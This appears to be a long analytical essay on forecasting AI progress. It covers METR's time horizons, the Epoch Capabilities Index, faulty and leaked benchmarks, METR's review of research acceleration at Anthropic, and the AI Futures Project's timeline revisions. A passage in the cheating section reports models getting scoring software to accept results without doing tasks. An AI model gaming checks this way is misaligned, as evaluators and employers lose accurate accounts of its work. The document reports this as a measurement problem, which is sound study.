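METR added both longer tasks and open-ended ones, and models did much worse on the open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

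Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this difference. It works best when software can check answers thousands of times, as with programs or calculations. It is much harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. A one-month horizon in 2027 would therefore mean that models can do a month's work of the kind that software can check. The figures are far lower in companies' own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed only 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

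### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's trend comes from one collection of tasks. Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Simply averaging the benchmarks wouldn't work, because few models have taken all of them. The old tests are too easy for new models, and old models would get almost nothing on the new ones. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. It then looks for the values that come closest to reproducing all the known scores at once:

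expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The scores of models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is. Epoch AI can use these overlaps to compare GPT-4 with GPT-6 Astra even where the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. For example, a model that scores 150 is not 20% more capable than one that scores 125.

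GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly eight. It later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year. The gap between 14 and 16 could easily come from a different choice of benchmarks or starting month, so it is poor evidence of a further acceleration.

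The change in 2024 is better supported, but it may not apply to all capabilities. Epoch AI found acceleration in three metrics, all of which mainly measure programming and mathematics, where companies have focused their training and software can check the answers. It found none in WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest change.

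ECI and METR's time horizon roughly agree on the pace of improvement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The horizon would then double every four months at 15 points a year, or every seven and a half months at eight points a year, which is close to METR's long-run figure. But the rule comes from models that METR had measured, so some agreement was guaranteed. It is more useful for guessing the horizons of models too strong for METR's older tasks. Naam thinks such guesses are badly misleading about real work, partly because companies' own research tasks are much messier.

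The ECI can't be used by itself to predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows what score an AGI would get. If the index keeps rising 15 points a year, the best model at the end of 2029 will score about 215, but no one knows whether that model would be like Kurzweil's educated human or just an extraordinarily good programmer. Horizons are easier to interpret because they are measured by how long tasks take people, but a forecaster still has to decide what length of task, at what success rate and in which kinds of work, would count as AGI.

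### Too few hard tasks, and cheating

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. If a model completes most of the 31, its measured time horizon depends on a few failures, and one more success can raise it by hours.

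By February METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). At a doubling time of 88.6 days, that range spans about 11 months of progress. David Rein of METR stressed that the estimate was very noisy, and Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months might have been a statistical artefact.

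In a progress report that month, METR (2026) called its new set of tasks "nearly saturated". In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks it introduced in November were meant to fix this, but if horizons keep doubling every few months, METR will soon need longer ones again. Timing a month-long task is expensive because it means paying several professionals to spend a month on it.

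Cheating makes the problem worse. A model cheats when it gets the scoring software to accept a result without doing the task properly, for instance by finding and copying the expected answer. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the curve.

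The highest of these estimates is about 25 times the lowest, a gap of more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. The lowest is the most useful to an employer because it counts faked results as failures. But that estimate may understate what the model could have done if it had tried the task honestly.

If an announcement gives a single time horizon with no confidence interval and no rule for handling cheating, that figure could be off by enough to move a predicted AGI date by a year.

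### Are the human times right?

METR treats its figure for how long each task takes humans as exact, although it may come from just a few people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without that assumption. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, presumably because METR's averages include only the people who finished. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

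The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the tasks take people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without getting steeper. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the one-month date by three and a half to eight months, depending on the doubling time, while the choice of window shifts it by 18 months.

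An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and the true horizons of recent models would have grown faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. He used AI to write almost all the code for his analysis. The analysis was only days old at the end of November, so other people have had little time to check it.

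Witkin's more basic objection, in *Against the METR graph*, is that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because METR timed a very small and biased sample of people on contrived tasks. In METR's tasks, unlike in most jobs, software marks the answer, no other agents get in the way, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences.

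Witkin is right about the tasks, and METR largely agrees. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work. But "almost nothing" goes too far, because the models METR ranks higher are also better programmers by most other measures, and the estimated doubling time would change little even if the human sample contained large errors. An eight-hour horizon on the graph still doesn't show that a model can do an ordinary eight-hour day's work, since METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

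### Saturated, faulty and leaked benchmarks

The ECI depends on the benchmarks that go into it, and a benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 140 on the ECI scale and a steepness of 0.1. A model that improves from 140 to 150 raises its expected score from 50% to 73%, while one that improves from 190 to 200 goes from 99.3% to 99.8%. Both gained ten ECI points, but on most tests nobody could distinguish the second gain from luck.

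The hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, was saturated 14 months after its launch. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. This was enormous progress, but forecasters can't extrapolate from it, because scores on a saturated benchmark stay flat whether models have stopped improving or are improving faster than ever.

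The two scores also come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors that affected 42% of its problems. The top tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. If an answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit, so errors can hide progress near the top of the scale. Correcting the key can then raise scores without any change in the models. The corrections can't account for most of a rise from 5% to 97.6%, but they could easily produce a gap of a few points between two rival models.

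SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software, had grading errors and leaked problems. In early 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had checks that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

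That makes at least 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If the faulty checks rejected every solution except the intended one, a perfect programmer who had never seen the problems might score only about 84%. A model that remembered the published fixes could score higher, so the last few points of improvement on such a test may come from memory. Faulty checks lower scores and leaked solutions raise them, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

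Keeping questions secret prevents most leaks, and an independent group can re-mark a sample of failed answers to look for errors in the answer key. Epoch AI's method also helps a little, since one bad benchmark among many has limited influence on a model's ECI. It helps much less if several benchmarks have the same fault or if companies train on questions like those in all of them.

### Changes of version

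METR has to replace its tasks as they become too easy for models, and each replacement can change the measured trend. In January it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 108.9 to 88.6 days, although the models were almost the same. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 to a one-month horizon now gives 1.2 years, compared with 1.5 using the old tasks.

METR attributes the change mainly to a different mix of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend line steeper.

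Costa (2026) measured this stretching in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of public evidence up to August 2026. He plotted the new horizons of seven models against their old ones, on logarithmic scales, and found a slope of 1.206. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same amount and left the doubling time unchanged. At 1.206, one doubling on the old version becomes about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Dividing the old doubling time of 108.9 days by 1.206 gives 90 days, very close to METR's new figure. Nearly all of the apparent speed-up in January therefore came from the new tasks.

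With only seven models, the slope is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, which barely excludes 1, and leaving out one model at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. Costa calculates that a comparison this small can reliably detect only a stretch of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% stretch would take around 31 models measured on both versions. The newer set of tasks may well be better, as METR says, but switching to it can still make an old trend look steeper.

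Costa also compared six models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 0.976 on the logit scale, which is common in statistics, so the new test looked like a uniformly harder version of the old one. The slope was 1.312 with plain percentages and 1.984 on a logarithmic scale. Depending on the scale, an analyst could honestly report that the new test spreads models out no more than the old one or almost twice as much. Anyone who joins two versions of a benchmark into one line should state the scale and show the models tested on both.

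### How much evidence the trends rest on

Costa had set out to build his own forecast, but the public data wouldn't support it. He wanted to relate training compute to capability, as a forecast like Cotra's must. Of his 62 models, 43 have a compute estimate and 26 have a METR horizon, but only seven have both. Companies rarely disclose the training compute of closed models, and he found no estimate for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every one from 2026.

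With data from only seven models, a forecaster can't tell whether longer horizons came from more computation, better algorithms, better data or more effort during the test. The forecaster can still extrapolate the horizon by date, as in the table above, but these data don't show how the trend would change if companies stopped buying more chips.

The count of seven partly reflects how Costa built his sample. None of his 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, has a METR horizon in his data, though METR's update log lists several that it measured before version 1.1, including DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Adding models like these would increase the overlap, but most of their horizons would come from the old version and need converting with his uncertain slope. His paper is a single-author preprint, and he describes the 62 models as a selected sample rather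 than a complete list.

Another reason for caution is that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his audit, excluding plain release records, came from METR. These results share the same tasks, human completion times and curve-fitting method, so if METR has underestimated how long its hardest tasks take people, all the recent horizons are wrong in the same direction. We would learn more about the doubling time from a second group with its own tasks and paid professionals than from another dozen models on METR's chart.

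## Checking whether AI research itself is speeding up

A trend line through past results projects progress forward at the rate of some earlier period. If AI systems now help researchers build better AI systems, that rate may be rising, in which case the line will put AGI too late. At twice the pace of 2024 and 2025, the three years left before Kurzweil's deadline would bring as much progress as six years at the earlier pace.

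Forecasters can also count the speed-up twice. A trend fitted to the models of 2026 already includes whatever help AI gave in building them. Anyone who shortens the latest doubling time because AI is accelerating research needs evidence of a further speed-up.

### Code, tasks, productivity and pace

Claims that AI is speeding up AI research may refer to the share of code AI writes, the tasks it completes without help, how much more each researcher gets done, or how fast the resulting models improve. Only the last directly changes an AGI date, and it is usually the smallest of the four numbers.

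A hypothetical researcher spends two days a week writing code, two days waiting for experiments to run and one day deciding what to try next. An AI then takes over all of the coding and does it almost instantly. It now writes 100% of the code and completes, without help, tasks that used to take up 40% of the week. The researcher finishes a week's work in three days and is therefore about 1.7 times as productive. If half of the company's progress came from research and half from larger training runs, its models now improve about 1.3 times as fast as before.

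Anthropic's reported gains also look smaller on closer inspection. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day that spring as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, staff using the best internal model in October thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. The measured pace of improvement, by contrast, had roughly doubled.

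Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized the sample size and framing of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report. A controlled trial would be more convincing, but the developers who expect the most from AI are the least willing to join a study in which they sometimes can't use it.

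In software outside the AI companies, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to want it. AI laboratories can use a better training method without first finding customers for it, so they may lose less of the gain from faster coding, but they do have to wait for experiments.

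### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of improvement comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

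METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing other evidence too, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

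The confidence interval describes the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR also warned that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any normal year look fast.

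Public models show much less acceleration. Epoch AI's index rose only slightly faster between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra than before. METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. If the doubling time since 2024 had halved after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, the leading model's horizon would have reached about 450 hours by September 2026, but Astra's was about 40 hours. The comparison mixes two companies and two versions of METR's tasks, but neither difference is likely to explain an 11-fold gap.

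Two things could reconcile the public record with METR's finding. First, METR included models that nobody outside Anthropic could test, three of which finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi points out that the released models alone could support the view that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. Second, Anthropic was catching up. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam attributes much of the company's public acceleration to this. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while, partly because its rivals have already shown what works, but it loses that advantage once it is in front. METR's "twice as fast" finding therefore applies to Anthropic, and the whole field may have accelerated much less.

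### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. This split is much less certain than the rise in the index, because nobody can observe how Anthropic's research would have gone without AI.

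According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. This may not contradict METR, because a company can also spend more on researchers and on computing for small experiments, which could speed up progress while training compute grew at its usual rate.

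Lifland and colleagues convert METR's estimates into an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7, meaning that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. This is consistent with AI accounting for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Taking 80% of the additional progress instead gives 1.8. The same logarithmic calculation turns METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.2 to 2.4, before allowing for doubt about the 80%.

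Making progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In the earlier example, half of the progress came from larger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't affect. The other half, from research, would have to go 2.4 times as fast to bring the total to 1.7. Faster coding alone could not achieve that, because waiting and deciding would still take three of the original five days. AI would also have to help people choose better experiments or get more out of each one. The example's proportions are invented, but if they are roughly right, METR's estimate implies that Claude was doing considerably more than speeding up coding.

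The estimate surprised careful forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to thezvi. Less than three months before the report, even the most aggressive version of the model that Lifland and colleagues use gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up research by 1.7 times or more by November. Lifland and colleagues responded by looking for mistakes in their model and moving their forecast dates earlier. That is reasonable, but they should keep some probability on METR having overestimated the speed-up, which would also explain the surprise.

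### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and that its conclusions depended on the redacted material, but it could not show readers why it had reached those conclusions.

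Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious reason to withhold a training method, but it seems a weaker reason to withhold every intermediate measure, since knowing how much another company improved tells a rival little about how to do the same.

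METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. This gives little reason to think METR invented or exaggerated the speed-up. But until someone else sees the same data, its report is better treated as informed judgement than as a reproducible result.

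### Why Anthropic's own estimates were lower

Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two already. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

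According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way. METR's complaint is fair, because most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to allow for 1.3 as easily as 1.97.

Even so, Anthropic's statement and METR's November estimate can both be true. Anthropic was describing how much AI sped up its research, while METR's factor of about two covers every cause. Counting only the part METR attributes to AI, the factor is 1.7 or 1.8, which is below two.

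Some of the difference also comes from the dates of the data. The technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than Haiku's because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae. A figure that rises whenever newer models are added could mean that progress is still accelerating, but with so few models, the last two or three may just have happened to be good.

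The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy includes thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Based on METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, it seemed to Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, that the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

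McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the weeks after METR's, including where the company stands against its policy. That analysis would be more useful if it gave separate figures, with ranges, for the overall pace and for AI's share of the increase.

### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI publish several other measures of how far they have automated their research. Most show how much work AI does, and therandomarchivist's *2027* collects some of the most striking.

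| Measure | Company's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automation index | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | Goal reached in September 2026 | Well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction |
| OpenAI's use of agents | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in August 2026 | Hours that agents run, whether or not the work is useful |
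| OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement | First public model to reach it in November 2026 | OpenAI's judgement of how much a model could help its researchers |

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work in its automation index, so a shared misunderstanding of what counts as leading could inflate the figure. A change in the mix of tasks could also raise it. If agents start running thousands of small experiments that no person would have bothered with, Claude will lead a larger share of the work even if the important projects go no faster.

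Research would be about 1.35 times as fast as before if the 26% figure is exactly right and refers to the researchers' former workload, that work now takes no human time, and everything else takes as long as it did. For the speedup to reach METR's estimate, Claude must also be speeding up work that people still lead. Staff told METR that it was. They described AI mainly as an assistant that could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though they saw "signs of life". In its May review, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially well before full automation.

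OpenAI's "intern" also depends on people. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities, and *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. A system that needs this much supervision can still be useful, especially when a researcher can run a hundred copies of it. But OpenAI's claim to have reached its goal does not mean that the system can complete a three-day project unsupervised.

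The November milestone comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the determination in full. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI defined High as help equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The next level, Critical, required fully automated AI research or a large and sustained increase in the pace of progress. High therefore concerns productivity, and a model could reach it without making the company's models improve twice as fast.

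In one of OpenAI's tests, the models rewrote the training process for a small language model. Astra cut the training time by an average of 42.87% and Sol by 14.59%, according to therandomarchivist. Training therefore ran about 1.75 times as fast with Astra's changes and 1.17 times as fast with Sol's. This is real AI research, but the goal was clear and each experiment was short, so the models could find out almost immediately whether a change had worked. A speedup on a small training process also may not carry over to the largest ones, which skilled engineers have already spent years improving.

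Judgement about which experiments to run may be harder to automate. TasteVal, a benchmark of this ability, gives two very different rates of improvement. Therandomarchivist reports that performance on its measure of experimental computing had recently doubled about every three months, while the quality of the final result on a fixed budget doubled only every 14.6 months. If experimental computing is scarce, the second measure is closer to what a laboratory cares about, because the laboratory has to get the best result it can from the computing it has.

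### How agents do on real research

Naam makes the most detailed case that forecasters overestimate what AI can do inside a laboratory. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for agents on tasks from their own staff. From these, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the capabilities index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

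Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the area might work up to ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as 160 minutes could then take an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes, which would reduce the gap at OpenAI from a factor of 33 to about three. Messier goals, unreliable tools and a lack of software to check the answer could account for the rest. Naam acknowledges that the *AI 2027* forecasters knew about the difference in timing and expected a gap between benchmarks and real work.

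A constant gap would delay a forecast without changing the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, agents would reach a given horizon on OpenAI's real tasks about 20 months after reaching it on the benchmark. That delay is significant for someone asking about 2029, but it doesn't settle the question.

Naam's claim that the gap is growing is much more damaging, because a lengthening delay could mean that agents take many more years to handle long research projects. His evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. However, four months is only about one doubling time, and researchers may have given the better agents harder problems of the same length. Another year of monthly figures would do much to settle this, particularly if OpenAI kept a fixed sample of old tasks and ran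 every new model on it.

Agents with short horizons can also speed up research a lot. Suppose a task takes a researcher an hour, and setting an agent to work on it and checking the result takes five minutes. If the agent succeeds half the time and the researcher does the other tasks by hand, each task takes the researcher an average of 35 minutes. That is 1.7 times as fast, even though the agent is too unreliable to work alone. Naam's figures are therefore strong evidence against the idea that agents can already replace researchers, but much weaker evidence against METR's finding that they help.

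Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. The original authors may have been strict because they knew how they had answered the questions themselves, and two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate. Still, the agents failed at the kind of work that companies would have to automate to do without human researchers, and it isn't clear that more engineering ability would have helped.

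Therandomarchivist describes a more successful test from October, RSI Arena, in which ten agents each received a language model that had learned only to continue text, along with a budget for experiments. All ten turned the model into a working assistant. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap to a version that people had trained. This shows that agents can carry a project through to a useful result when the goal is well known and earlier researchers have published how to reach it, whereas Kirgis and colleagues asked for something new.

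### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

AI could make research somewhat faster without starting an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. Whether that happens depends on two quantities. Suppose each doubling in the quality of AI software makes research s times as fast, and the next doubling takes d times as much research because people have already found the easier improvements. Then:

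time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × (d ÷ s)

If the last doubling took 12 months and d is 2, an s of 1.5 makes the next doubling take 16 months and the one after that about 21. Progress slows even though AI is helping, because the work gets harder at a faster rate than the help improves. With an s of 2.5, the next two doublings take 9.6 and 7.7 months, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it, such as the supply of chips for experiments.

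We can't tell from METR's factor of two which of these cases we are in. Anthropic may have got most of the benefit by adopting good coding agents, a gain that a company makes once. In that case, it would continue at the new pace without accelerating further. METR considered a major acceleration surprising in the first place, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends on growing amounts of computing power.

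METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in the result. Because Anthropic redacted the analysis, outsiders can't tell whether METR found plenty of spare capacity or too little evidence of a limit.

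Outsiders can still check the pace when Anthropic releases the models that METR saw, or their successors. If Anthropic's models keep improving at twice their earlier rate, its best public model should gain about as much on Epoch AI's index in the year from October 2026 as the old trend predicted for two years. A gain of only one year's worth would suggest that the speed-up had faded or had only ever appeared in Anthropic's own measurements, unless the company was holding back its strongest models.

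## Turning the evidence into a forecast that can be revised

To use the evidence about time horizons, missing abilities and faster research, a forecaster has to turn it into a probability for each year. The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts of this kind. It revised them in April, August and November 2026 and explained the reasons for each change.

### How the AI Futures model produces a date

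Kurzweil and Cotra used the brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need. The AI Futures Project thinks the performance of existing models is now better evidence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a model with three stages. AI first takes over coding, until it reaches the automated coder milestone. It then gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments, until it becomes a superhuman AI researcher. In the last stage, AI improves itself. Some simulations of this stage reach superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until more computing power is available.

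The forecasters give each uncertain quantity a range and run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. If the automated coder arrives before 2030 in 60% of the runs, its estimated chance of arriving by then is 60%. Only some of the ranges are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasters then adjust the output by hand. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

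The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires. Nobody has built one, so the forecasters extrapolate something they can measure until it reaches the level they think an automated coder would have. They have used time horizon, coding speed-up and revenue.

Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at four hours in early 2026. Kokotajlo guesses that an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is nine doublings away, so at his estimate of four months per doubling, an AI would reach it in early 2029. Requiring three working years instead would add about six months. The full forecasting model then adjusts this extrapolation for changes in computing growth and for AI's help with research.

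In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, switched to coding speed-up as their preferred method. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers at AGI companies twice as fast, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain is the speed-up minus 1, because a speed-up of 1 means no help at all:

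months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1))

With his numbers this comes to 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The result depends heavily on the present speed-up, which nobody has measured well. The fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in April would move the date up to autumn 2027. A METR study of developers found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought these were underestimates. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030.

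For the revenue method, the forecasters relate the leading AI company's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for each 15-point rise in that score. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue is easier to measure than a speed-up in coding, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

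Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement is weak evidence because he chose the inputs for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the simple speed-up model's results before choosing his own values.

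### Three revisions in 2026

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | No forecast yet |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | No forecast yet |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 | Not stated |
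| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | 2027 | Probably 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier, mainly because new models had continued the fast trend seen since 2024 and METR's revised tasks made that trend look steeper. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his from five and a half to four and a half. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, based on his favorable impression of Claude Opus 4.6 rather than on a measurement. Assuming a constant doubling time, that reduction moves his date about six months earlier, which is roughly a third of the total shift.

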